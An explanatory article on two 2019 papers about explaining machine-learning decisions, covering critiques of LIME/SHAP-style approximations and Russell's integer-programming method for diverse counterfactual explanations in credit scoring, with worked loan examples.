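# Two 2019 papers on explaining AI decisions: "Explaining Explanations in AI" and Russell's diverse counterfactuals

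## What problem did the two papers address?

Explainable AI research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems intelligible to the people who build them, work with them or depend on them for a loan, parole or a diagnosis. Two papers on the subject appeared at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT\*), held in Atlanta from 29 to 31 January 2019. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argued in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that most methods in the field produce simplified models of a system, and that people affected by the system's decisions need something else. Russell (2019) offered an algorithm for one alternative in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*. If a loan application is refused, for instance, the algorithm looks for several different changes to the applicant's data, each of which would have led to approval.

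Brent Mittelstadt is an ethicist, Chris Russell a machine-learning researcher and Sandra Wachter a lawyer. At the time of the conference, Mittelstadt and Wachter worked at the University of Oxford and Russell at the University of Surrey, and all three were also affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute in London. They later coordinated an Oxford programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies, which launched after both papers. The Oxford Internet Institute announced the programme on 16 December 2019 in *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (2019) and expected it to run until 2022. On the page *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, the institute now gives project dates of January 2019 to December 2024. The early start date probably reflects the projects that the programme brought together, which Mittelstadt described at the launch as already under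 way at the institute.

That end date has passed, but Oxford still describes the programme in the present tense. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Brent Mittelstadt*, Mittelstadt coordinates this "research group" and is Professor of Data Ethics and Policy and the institute's Director of Research. The Oxford Internet Institute names Wachter as the programme's leader. She is Professor of Technology and Regulation at Oxford and also holds a Humboldt Professorship at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. Oxford used the same professorial titles for both in October 2026, when it published Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), *Expert Comment*. Russell joined the Oxford staff from Amazon's cloud business in 2023 as Dieter Schwarz Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy, and the Oxford Internet Institute lists him as a founding member of the programme.

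### Black-box models and how people explain them

A classifier is a function that takes a record and returns a category or a score. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return a score, and the bank would approve everyone above a cut-off. A training procedure produces the rule by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the known results of past cases. A loan officer can read a model with three weights, but image-recognition networks already had more than ten million in 2017. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) compares that figure with the seven or so items a person can hold in working memory. A black-box model is a trained model that gets from input to output in a way too complex for a person to follow. Its builders may know every weight and still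 be unable to say why it rejected a particular applicant.

Which explanation is helpful depends on who is asking. A builder wants to know whether the system works as intended, while the applicant has other concerns, including what Mittelstadt and colleagues phrase as "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?"

One response is to make the model transparent, so that a person can understand how it works internally. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its separate parts or to the procedure that trained it. The other response is to give a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for how a finished model behaved without describing its internal workings. The explanation may be a sentence, a picture highlighting the pixels that most influenced an image classifier, or a few past cases that the model treats as similar to the present one.

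Much of the field had settled on another post-hoc method, the local approximation, which is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one near a single case. A researcher can feed the complex model many slight variants of one applicant's record, note the outputs, and fit a simple formula to them. The formula gives each variable a weight, so income might appear to matter twice as much as debt for this applicant. LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools, produce weights of this general kind.

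A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another result. In Russell's example, a bank turns down an applicant with an income of $30,000, and the explanation is that the applicant would have received the loan with an income of $45,000. The applicant learns one fact about the model's behaviour but nothing about its weights. This is a kind of contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this outcome rather than that one?" Tim Miller's review of social-science research found that people ordinarily want contrastive explanations. The idea is older in philosophy, where David Lewis analysed counterfactual statements in 1973 using "possible worlds" close to the actual one. Russell credits David Martens and Foster Provost with the first use of the technique in machine learning, in 2013, to find which words to remove from a web page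 so that a classifier would assign it to a different category.

### The 2017 proposal

The three authors had made the general case for counterfactuals before the Atlanta conference, in a law-review article about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the GDPR gives people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it gives no binding right. The word "explanation" occurs only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, and even a binding right would cover only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. (The EU's Court of Justice ruled on explanations under the GDPR in 2025.) Explanations also faced practical obstacles, because nobody knew how to convey the logic of a very large model to a layperson, and companies wanted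 to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system.

Their way round these obstacles was to ask what the person affected would do with an explanation. They named three purposes:

- to understand why the system reached a particular decision;
- to contest the decision;
- to learn what to change in order to get a better result next time.

Wachter and colleagues argued that none of the three requires opening the black box. For the second, the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves but does not oblige a company to say which of the data mattered, so someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of entries. A counterfactual about income directs the applicant to the income entry. The applicant has grounds for a challenge if that figure is wrong, and otherwise knows whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again. Wachter and colleagues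 wanted organisations to give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the law required it.

"Explaining Explanations in AI" also criticized local approximations, using a curve that showed how a score depends on a single variable. The paper drew straight-line approximations to the curve at one point, each covering a different range around it. Some lines sloped up and others down. Suppose a person wants to bring the score to −10 or lower. The line that best fitted the curve at the point itself predicted a score of −10 when the variable was −2.5, but the true score there was 91.5. Two of the other lines were flat and implied that the score could only be 0. The counterfactual gave a usable answer, which was to change the variable to 2.15. The curve was conveniently wavy, so the example proves that such failures can happen but not how often they do. The paper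 also conceded that the two methods are hard to compare, because a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the slope at a point.

### Finding the nearest different record

Training holds the past records fixed and adjusts the weights. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues did the reverse: they held the weights fixed and adjusted the record. Write x for the person's actual record, x′ for an altered one, f(x′) for the model's output on the altered record and y′ for the output the person would like. The aim is to find the x′ nearest to x for which f(x′) equals y′. They expressed it as a single objective:

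min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term, weighted by λ, penalizes distance from the desired output, and d(x, x′) penalizes distance from the real record. In practice, one solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ after each attempt, until the output is close enough to the desired one.

Everything then depends on what "near" means. A dollar of income and one more credit card are both changes of one unit, but they are hardly changes of the same size. Wachter and colleagues therefore used a weighted distance, the sum of the changes to each variable, each divided by how much that variable usually varies:

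d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For income, it is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income in the data.

In an invented example, five past applicants earned $20,000, $28,000, $30,000, $36,000 and $60,000. The median is $30,000, and the gaps from it are $10,000, $2,000, $0, $6,000 and $30,000, so the median gap, or MAD, is $6,000. The same five people held 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 credit cards, which gives a median of 3 and a MAD of 1. A new applicant earns $30,000 and has three cards. Either raising the income to $45,000 or giving up all three cards would secure the loan.

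- Raising the income costs 15,000 / 6,000 = 2.5.
- Giving up the cards costs 3 / 1 = 3.

The income change is nearer, so the search would return it. Without the division, the comparison would be 15,000 against 3, and the search would return the change in cards only because incomes are in the thousands of dollars.

The median also keeps one extreme case from distorting the scale. If the richest of the five had earned $600,000, the MAD for income would still be $6,000, but the standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would rise from about $13,600 to about $229,000. Adding up absolute changes rather than their squares also tends to produce sparse answers, in which only a few variables change. This is an advantage because people can take in a short list of changes more easily than a long one.

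Wachter and colleagues used a data set about law students to show how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly average. With a plain squared distance, parts of the answers made no sense. Race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black, took values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the MAD-weighted distance, and race still forced to 0 or 1, all five grade averages stayed the same. Three answers changed only the exam score, while the other two, for the two black students in the sample, also changed the student's race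 to white.

That last result was informative because a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the model's output for that person depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that the output is independent of race, since the search may have found a smaller change elsewhere. The authors recommended large-scale statistical analysis for detecting bias.

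Explanations for a second network, which estimated diabetes risk from eight variables, were similarly short. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. Both experiments were demonstrations on a few records, and neither showed the explanations to the people they described.

### What the 2017 paper left open

The method searched from random starting points and kept the best answer it found, which was not guaranteed to be the closest. It also needed a large λ to hit the target precisely, which makes the calculation sensitive to numerical error. To keep race to its two permitted values, the search was run once with each value and the closer result was kept. This is easy with one two-valued variable, but ten would need 1,024 runs. Real credit files contain variables that are even harder to handle, including some that hold either a number or a special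 code for missing information.

The other unresolved problem was how to offer more than one counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues saw that a single counterfactual might involve something the applicant cannot change, even though a different change would have worked, so they recommended giving people a diverse set. They suggested drawing the set from the different solutions the search reached from different starting points. They left it to future research to decide which counterfactuals a person should receive and what would make a set of them sufficient.

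They also acknowledged that the method treats variables as independent of one another. Someone who raises their income by changing career may also change other entries in their file, and may then not get the promised result. Their defence was that independence is a sensible assumption for a person looking for errors in a file, and that it would be asking a great deal of companies to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. That defence is good for contesting a decision but weaker for planning the next application, where the applicant has to change their actual circumstances and cannot edit one entry at a time.

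Russell's 2019 paper kept the definition of a counterfactual and addressed how to compute valid ones reliably and how to find several. The joint paper, "Explaining Explanations in AI", looked at the rest of the field and asked whether the local approximations that many researchers were building should be called explanations.

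## Are simplified models of an AI system explanations of it?

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word "explanation" from fields that had studied it much longer. In 2017, Tim Miller and two colleagues reviewed a reading list on explainable AI and found that no paper on it used social-science research into how people explain things. Mittelstadt and colleagues compared how machine learning and these older fields use the word. They concluded that local approximations work like scientific models, which serve experts well but can mislead other people. Someone who wants to know why a system turned them down is usually asking a narrower question.

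Philosophers distinguish full scientific explanations, which trace the whole causal chain behind an event or appeal to general laws, from everyday explanations, which give some of the causes of one event. Mittelstadt and colleagues interpreted the public demand for explanations of AI as a demand for the everyday kind, such as some of the causes of an applicant's being refused credit rather than a theory of credit scoring.

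### Approximations as scientific models

"Explaining Explanations in AI" compares simplified models of AI systems mainly to Newtonian physics. Schools teach Newtonian physics first, and it is accurate enough for most engineering, but it fails at very large and very small scales. GPS satellites would give inaccurate positions if their designers ignored general relativity. A physicist could in principle describe a bridge particle by particle, but nobody could compute or read the description, so scientists use approximations that hold over a limited range. The statistician George Box summed this up in the maxim "All models are wrong, but some are useful."

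"Explaining Explanations in AI" uses a scheme from the philosopher Mary Hesse to describe how a model can be partly right. A positive analogy is a property the model is known to share with the thing it represents, a negative analogy is a known mismatch, and a neutral analogy is a property nobody has checked. Suppose a linear formula imitates a bank's classifier near one applicant. Both give lower scores as debt rises, which is a positive analogy. The formula adds the separate effects of debt and income, while in the classifier those effects interact, which is a negative analogy. Whether the formula still holds for someone with twice the income is a neutral analogy until somebody tests it.

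People who can sort the properties in this way find an approximation very useful. Mittelstadt and colleagues called it a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, because an engineer can use it to answer any number of what-if questions within its range, and so learn more than a single explanation would provide. An applicant who receives the same formula doesn't know where it stops being accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that developers generally avoided testing their approximations or describing the range over which they held.

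### How the weights depend on the comparison

A linear approximation involves a trade-off between the simplicity of the formula, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy there. On the wavy curve in the previous section, a straight line is accurate only over a short stretch, and a formula that matched more of the curve would have to be more complicated.

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with an example from Miller about insects. Suppose someone thinks a creature is a bee because they have heard that it has six legs and four wings. If they learn that it has three wings, they will still think it is a bee, but one that has lost a wing. If they learn that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. The effect of missing wings therefore depends on how many are missing, and no single weight for "wings" can capture that. The person will call the creature a spider only if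 it has eight legs and no wings. A linear formula has to divide the credit for that conclusion between legs and wings, although neither change would be enough by itself.

One way to deal with changes of different sizes is to consider only vanishingly small ones, so that each weight is the slope of the model's output at the applicant's exact position. This slope is well defined, but it applies only at that point, can be unstable and predicts little. LIME instead treats each feature as either on or off, and gives more influence to the combinations closest to the real case.

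Switching a feature off raises what "Explaining Explanations in AI" treats as the central question: "the contribution compared to what?" For a word in a document, the natural comparison is the same document without it. A salary is harder because the bank's classifier accepts only records with a valid salary, so switching it off means substituting another salary. An income of $30,000 may look irrelevant compared with $28,000 and decisive compared with $60,000. Images have the same problem. Replacing parts of a picture with grey makes grey pixels appear to have no effect. Blurring those parts preserves their colours, so the classifier seems to rely only on fine texture. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that compares each input with a reference value, leaves the choice of reference to the user.

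Even with a baseline settled, a linear formula usually can't match the model on every input. Twenty on/off features have more than a million combinations, but a linear formula for them contains only 21 numbers, so its designer must decide which combinations matter most. Mittelstadt and colleagues drew the options as different weightings of the corners and edges of a cube. In an invented example with two features, a bank refuses anyone who has a missed payment or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. If refusal is 1 and approval is 0, the contribution the formula assigns to each feature depends on the weighting.

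| Comparison | Weight of each feature |
|---|---|
| Switch one feature off, starting from the real applicant | 0 |
| Fit a formula to all four combinations, halving a combination's influence for each feature switched off | 1/3 |
| Switch the features on one at a time and average over both orders | 1/2 |
| Switch one feature on, starting from an applicant with neither | 1 |

The zero comes from the edges nearest the real case, which the authors associated with DeepLIFT. Removing either the missed payment or the short history alone leaves the applicant refused because of the other. The 1/3 comes from a LIME-style fit. Its best formula, 4/9 plus 1/3 for each feature present, is not exactly right for any of the four combinations. The 1/2 is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a gain among players, on which SHAP is based. Whichever feature is added first changes the outcome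 from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets half the credit on average.

All four answers are arithmetically correct. An applicant can learn from the zero that fixing one problem alone won't help, and from the 1 that either problem is enough for a refusal. But an applicant who saw only a chart with two zeros could reasonably conclude that neither problem mattered. Mittelstadt and colleagues held that none of the three tools' weightings can be judged better than the others until we know what the weights are for.

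### How far the methods disagree in practice

Later work measured how often such differences arise with real models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this phenomenon and reported that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the 2022 study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

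*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports a similar result for lending. The study trained a model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and ranked its features by overall importance, using SHAP on 100 test cases and LIME on 50. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but two random lists of ten from the model's 17 input columns would share about six. The correlation between the two orderings was 0.43, so the methods put roughly seven in ten pairs of features in the same order. With so few features, chance could easily produce a correlation that high (p = 0.18). The rankings are averages over many applicants, and the two samples differed in size, so the study doesn't show how often one applicant would get conflicting answers.

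Some of the variation is sampling noise, because a second run of SHAP or LIME usually uses a different sample of altered records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared five runs on each case and found that on one credit data set even the top-ranked feature often changed. More computation can reduce this noise. With the full training set as the comparison, disagreement between runs on a diabetes data set rounded to zero. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's weights for a single case varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

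The four answers in the table come from different definitions of importance, so no amount of computation would reconcile them. Sarpong and Commey list five choices behind methods of this kind, including, again, "Compared to what?", and argue that every method has to make some of them. They think "Which of these two conflicting attributions is correct?" is usually a badly formed question, and they want researchers to publish the choices alongside the weights. Their argument supports the 2019 paper's diagnosis, but approximations are still useful to anyone who needs only a rough list of influential features, such as an engineer looking for a bug.

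Applicants rarely see the weights themselves, and turning the weights into prose can add errors. Pratama and Tseng gave the top-ranked features to a small language model and had it write the reasons for a decision. In one case they audited, the written reasons described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when their weights lowered it.

### Can a false model give understanding?

Two philosophers accept the comparison with scientific models but draw the opposite conclusion. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that these methods don't produce explanations in the traditional philosophical sense, because such explanations have to be true and nobody can give a true causal account of a particular black-box decision. Páez therefore wants the field to aim for understanding, which is possible even with a partly false model. A subway map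 distorts distances and the course of the tunnels, but passengers can find their way with it because it gets the lines and stations right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

Páez defends simplified models that show how a system works as a whole, but is much more critical of methods that only record which inputs go with which outputs. Páez argues that to settle for these methods is "to embrace the black box", because a person who changes an input and watches the result has a weak basis for predicting other cases. This criticism applies to counterfactual explanations as much as to LIME, because neither examines the model's internal workings.

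*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends LIME against the objection that an approximation provides only a rationalization, because it computes something different from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that successful science is full of idealizations, which are deliberate misrepresentations that make a pattern easier to see. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME similarly sets the influence of minor features to zero. In a well-known demonstration, it showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which was true and useful to know even though the classifier was not a linear formula.

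Fleisher's argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that a false model can't produce understanding. Fleisher counts "Explaining Explanations in AI" among the doubters, but that paper allows that approximations can explain when their limits are "clearly documented and understood by recipients". Fleisher likewise defends the gas law partly on the grounds that its limits are well understood. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the people who receive these approximations know where they fail, which is an empirical question. Fleisher also concedes that successful uses may be rare at present, partly because the methods disagree with one another. Fleisher's 2023 talk abstract, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, describes that disagreement as one of the biggest problems facing the field.

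Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to tell a good idealization from a bad one. The Dutch health institute once modelled nitrogen pollution from roads as if it spread only five kilometres, while letting pollution from farms travel much further. This saved computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped. On the theory Sullivan applies, the gas law succeeds because it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. One test for an AI explanation would be to remove every feature it treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. The two zeros in the loan example fail this test, since removing both problems turns the refusal into an approval. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run this test on real tools. A cruder measure is how often an approximation gives the same output as the original model. Sullivan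 cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method matched the original only about 85% of the time.

The audience matters as well. Physicists know that gas molecules interact, so the ideal gas law doesn't mislead them, but a loan applicant can't be expected to know what LIME leaves out. Sullivan states the concern in "Explaining Explanations in AI" more exactly and applies it to counterfactuals too.

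Even a perfect idealization would describe only the classifier. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to show how the world works. A bank might learn that its classifier relies on debt without learning that debt causes default. Oh and Jin extend this argument to counterfactuals and to circuit-level accounts, which describe a network's internal operations.

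### From everyday explanations to contrastive ones

In the second half of their 2019 argument, Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on three findings from Miller's review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

- Everyday explanations are contrastive, as the previous section noted, and people are most likely to ask for one when an event seems abnormal or breaks a norm.
- They are selective. Nobody expects a complete list of causes, and the person explaining picks one or two that suit the question and that the listener doesn't already take for granted.
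- They are social. The two people exchange information, and the explainer adjusts the account to what the other person believes and can follow.

A counterfactual is contrastive by design, and it is selective if it changes only a few variables. But a single altered record is hardly social, so "Explaining Explanations in AI" goes beyond the existing methods and draws on work that treats explanation in conversation as a form of argument, in which people give causes and also defend them. If that is right, an applicant who can question an explanation can also question whether the decision was justified. Its authors wanted explanations to support that kind of dialogue and make decisions easier to contest.

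Contrastive explanations have weaker support from philosophy than from psychology. Mittelstadt and colleagues reported that David-Hillel Ruben doubted that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thought traditional theories could handle the contrast even if they were. They answered on practical grounds that a contrastive explanation is easier to produce than an account of the whole model, because it deals with a single case, and that Miller had found that people prefer it. But Miller's evidence came largely from people explaining things to one another, and Mittelstadt and colleagues did not test whether a computed counterfactual satisfies the same preference.

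Páez objects that "Explaining Explanations in AI" conflates two different questions. The answer to "why was the loan refused rather than approved?" is a fact about what happened, such as a missed payment, while the answer to "what would have led to approval?" is a hypothetical statement. In simple cases the second answer points to the first. For example, the loan might have been approved if the applicant had not missed the payment. But a $15,000 raise might also have secured the loan, and it would be odd to call the lack of a raise the reason for the refusal.

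Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered record and seeing whether the result changes. This is its main advantage over an approximation. In the two-feature loan example, the nearest approved record has no missed payment and a longer history, and this result doesn't depend on a fitted formula that could be inaccurate.

As with choosing a baseline, someone still has to judge which outcome to use as the contrast and how to measure distance. Changing the scale can change which record counts as nearest, as the credit-card example in the previous section showed. Sullivan regards this selection as itself a form of idealization, because it treats some alternatives as relevant and sets the others aside. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues more generally that a good explanation has to fit the recipient's mental model, which depends on the person,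 their goal and the circumstances, so the task of producing one is still ill-defined.

Mittelstadt and colleagues conceded much of this. They called relevance a "more pressing" concern for contrastive methods than accuracy, because such methods return a single data point. An applicant who suspects the bank penalized them for a recent change of address learns nothing about it from a record that differs from theirs only in income.

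## How does Russell's algorithm find several possible alternatives?

An invented lender shows how the algorithm works. It scores credit files with a linear formula and approves anyone who scores 0 or more:

score = m − 5q + 30N − 20

Here m is the number of months since the applicant last missed a payment, from 0 to 80, and q is the number of recent inquiries, or checks that other lenders have made on the file. N is 1 for someone who has never missed a payment and 0 for everyone else. When N is 1, the lender enters m as 0. One applicant last missed a payment three months ago and has two inquiries, so the score is 3 − 10 − 20 = −27. Suppose the weighted distance adds 0.05 for each month of change in m, 0.5 for each inquiry of change in q, and 1 for a change in N.

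### Why the 2017 search was unstable

The 2017 method uses a penalty with weight λ for missing the target, but does not require the score to reach it. If only m can change, the method minimizes λ(m − 30)² + 0.05(m − 3), which is lowest at m = 30 − 0.025/λ. With λ at 0.01, the answer is 27.5 months, and an applicant who waited that long would still be 2.5 points short. With λ at 1, the shortfall is 0.025 points. The shortfall shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so λ has to be large.

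A large λ makes the minimum hard to find. Russell compared the resulting shape to a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary, where records score exactly the target. The sides are steep because any departure from the target adds a large penalty, while the floor slopes gently towards the nearest record. A program that moves downhill in steps must take tiny ones to avoid bouncing between the sides, so it moves slowly along the floor. The distance also has a kink wherever a variable equals its original value, and the best answers lie on these kinks because they leave most variables unchanged.

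Russell removed the penalty and instead searched for the nearest record whose score reaches the threshold. With a linear classifier and a distance that adds up absolute changes, this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. The score is allowed to exceed the threshold because changing a yes/no variable can make it overshoot.

### Variables that mix numbers and codes

Credit files complicate this because some of their variables are mixed, holding either a number from a range or one of a few special codes. In a data set released by the credit-scoring company FICO, "months since most recent delinquency" can be a number of months or one of three codes:

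- −7 means that the condition was not met, for example because the person has no missed payments.
- −8 means that there are no usable accounts or inquiries.
- −9 means that there is no credit bureau record.

If a model treats these codes as ordinary numbers, a clean record (−7) ranks below a payment missed this month (0), and a search could suggest a meaningless value such as −3. Going from −7 to −8 would also count as a small change, like going from 7 months to 8, even though it replaces a clean history with no usable history.

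Statisticians usually split such a variable into several columns. One holds the number, or a fixed value F (typically 0) if the record has a code. Each of the others is an indicator for one code, equal to 1 if the record has that code and 0 otherwise. In the invented formula, m and N together encode one mixed variable with a single code.

Linear classifiers perform much better on data in this form, but a search can now switch on two codes at once, or part of one. If N can take any value between 0 and 1, the smallest change that gains the applicant 27 points is to raise N from 0 to 0.9. That value is meaningless, because an applicant either has missed a payment or has not, so N must be 0 or 1.

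### The mixed polytope and the integer program

Russell's mixed polytope is a set of linear constraints that keep the encoding consistent. For a variable that can hold either a number from L to U or one of k codes, c is the number column, e₁ to eₖ are the code indicators, and d is an extra indicator that is 1 when the variable holds a number. The amounts l and u are the decrease and increase from F.

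- d + e₁ + … + eₖ = 1
- c = F − l + u
- 0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L)·d
- 0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F)·d
- each indicator lies between 0 and 1

When a code is fully on, d must be 0, which forces l and u to 0 and fixes c at F. When d is 1, every code is off and c can take any value from L to U.

These constraints still allow the 0.9 answer. With F at 0 and N at 0.9, d is 0.1, so m can be as high as 8, which permits the applicant's 3. Russell pointed out that the constraints would be enough if the algorithm only had to minimize a linear function, but that the condition on the score can make a fractional answer optimal. The algorithm therefore also requires every indicator to be exactly 0 or 1. This makes the problem a mixed integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

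A solver can handle the whole-number requirement by splitting the problem into cases. With N at 0, the nearest approved record has m = 30, at a distance of 27 × 0.05 = 1.35. With N at 1, m becomes 0 and the score is 30 − 10 − 20 = 0, at a distance of 1 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.15. The program returns the second answer, that the applicant would have been approved with no missed payments. Unlike the 2017 search, it guarantees that no permitted record is nearer.

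The printed equations in Russell's paper contain slips that matter to anyone implementing the method. They have L − F instead of F − L, and r and R instead of u and U. The condition on the score also multiplies the classifier's weights by the size of each change instead of the new value. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, give the bounds correctly and call the formulation "a crucial advance".

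The weights on changes also need adjusting, because the median absolute deviation is zero for a yes/no variable. For these variables, Russell instead used the standard deviation, multiplied by about 0.67 to put it on the same scale. (The paper gives the right formula for this constant but prints its reciprocal, 1.48.) Using the standard deviation gives more weight to switches into rare states. Switching into a state that half the population shares has a weight of about 3.0, compared with 6.2 for a state that 6% share.

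Russell also resets F for each applicant. If the applicant's record has a number, F becomes that number, so that switching to a code adds no extra distance. In the example, the first answer would then have a distance of 1 instead of 1.15. If the record has a code, F becomes the median, so that switching to a number gives a typical value. The classifier's constants have to change to match.

### Getting a second answer

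Restarting the 2017 search from different places can't produce different answers for a linear classifier, because the objective then has only one minimum. Russell instead solves the program repeatedly and, after each answer, bans the changes it used:

- If the answer switched a variable to a new code, that code is off limits, but the variable's other codes remain available.
- If it replaced a code with a number, the variable can no longer switch to a number.
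- If it changed one number to another, the number is frozen, but the variable can still switch to a code.

The algorithm adds these bans one at a time and immediately drops any that would leave no solution. It stops when an answer repeats.

In the example, the first answer sets N to 1, so the algorithm bans that change. The next closest answer is m = 30, at a distance of 1.35, meaning the applicant would have to wait another 27 months. The algorithm then tries to hold m at 3. The score would then be only −17 even with no inquiries, so the algorithm drops this constraint, gets m = 30 again and stops.

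The finished list omits some alternatives. The applicant would also qualify with m = 25 and one inquiry, at a distance of 1.60, so they could apply five months sooner if an inquiry dropped off the file. The algorithm never lists this option because it searches for an answer that leaves m unchanged and stops when there is none. Russell considered it an advantage that the lists avoid "gratuitous diversity", meaning extra answers that only add to a change the person needs anyway.

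### The law-school and credit tests

Russell first returned to the five law students from the 2017 paper, this time using logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Russell coded race as a mixed variable whose only number was 0 and whose only code was 1, for black. This prevented impossible values such as −0.7, which the earlier method had produced.

The classifier predicted above-average results for one student who was not black and had an LSAT score of 39.0 and a grade average of 3.1. The algorithm found three changes that would each make the prediction below average: an LSAT score of 33.9, a grade average of 2.5, or being black. The third answer directly shows the classifier's racial bias. In 2017, race had appeared only in the answers for black students. Only 6% of the people in the data were black, so changing race usually counted as a bigger change than changing an exam score.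 Russell noted that a slightly weaker bias might never have shown up.

Several answers are therefore better than one for detecting bias, but they can still fail to reveal it. The fifth student, who was not black and had a below-average prediction, received only one answer, an LSAT score of 36.4 instead of 18.3. This answer did not involve race, although the classifier was the same as for the other students.

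The second test used FICO's data on home-equity credit lines. The classifier predicted whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Splitting the mixed variables turned 23 columns into 56. Russell did not attempt a comparison with the 2017 search, because running it once for every combination of states would have taken about 4 million runs (4¹¹).

Some of the answers were short and useful. One refused applicant would have been approved if the external risk estimate had been 72 rather than −9, the code for a missing estimate. The applicant would therefore know exactly what to correct. The weights of even a linear classifier like this one can be misleading. Here, the weight for a missing estimate was positive, which looks favourable, but an ordinary estimate added far more to the score.

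Answers further down the lists were much less helpful. The last answer for another applicant changed 13 variables and required the oldest account to be 803 months old (nearly 67 years) instead of 88. It also set the total number of accounts to −9, the code for no bureau record. The mixed polytope guarantees only that each value is valid in its own column, and together these values don't describe a sensible credit history.

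Russell attributed the long answers to the greedy procedure, which never undoes earlier choices. A group of large changes can bring the record almost to the threshold and then stay in every later answer, while the changes to minor variables differ from one answer to the next. Russell recommended cutting the list short before showing it to consumers, and suggested that a less greedy search could produce more varied answers.

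Russell demonstrated the method on a handful of records, but reported no running times and did not test the explanations on users. The evidence for stability was one pair of similar applicants who received similar lists. The method was also limited to linear classifiers, though these are common in lending.

### Other ways to build the list

At the same conference, Ustun, Spangher and Liu's *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) presented an integer program for studying recourse, a person's ability to change an unfavourable automated decision by changing their own circumstances. The program considers only changes a person can make, so its answers would never require the applicant to have a spotless history. If no permitted change works, it proves that the person has no recourse. It bans combinations of variables used in earlier answers but allows those variables in new combinations,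 so it would find the 25-month answer that Russell's rules miss. It does not handle mixed variables. It solved each problem in less than a tenth of a second.

Ustun and colleagues also used the program to audit whole models. In one test, they compared a credit model trained on all ages with one trained without anyone under 35. They measured the difficulty of recourse by how far a person would have to move up or down the population's ranking on at least one variable. For the median young adult, this was 14 percentile points with the first model and 66 with the second. Russell's paper has no such test.

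Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) took a different approach in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. Their tool, DiCE, uses gradient descent to search for the whole set of answers at once, and rewards answers that are far from one another. For two answers at distance D, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart. DiCE works with any differentiable model, including neural networks, but it starts from random points and isn't guaranteed to find the nearest answers.

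Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with Russell's method on linear models, using 500 test cases from each data set. DiCE always found as many valid answers as they requested, and its answers were more diverse. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice data set with five variables, Russell's method never found more than four answers. The comparison somewhat favours DiCE, because Russell's method is designed to stop when its rules produce nothing new.

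Researchers still have no agreed definition of diversity. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues compared more than 30 methods in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). They found that some methods vary the values, some vary the actions a person would take, and others vary the criteria for a good explanation.

### Beyond linear models

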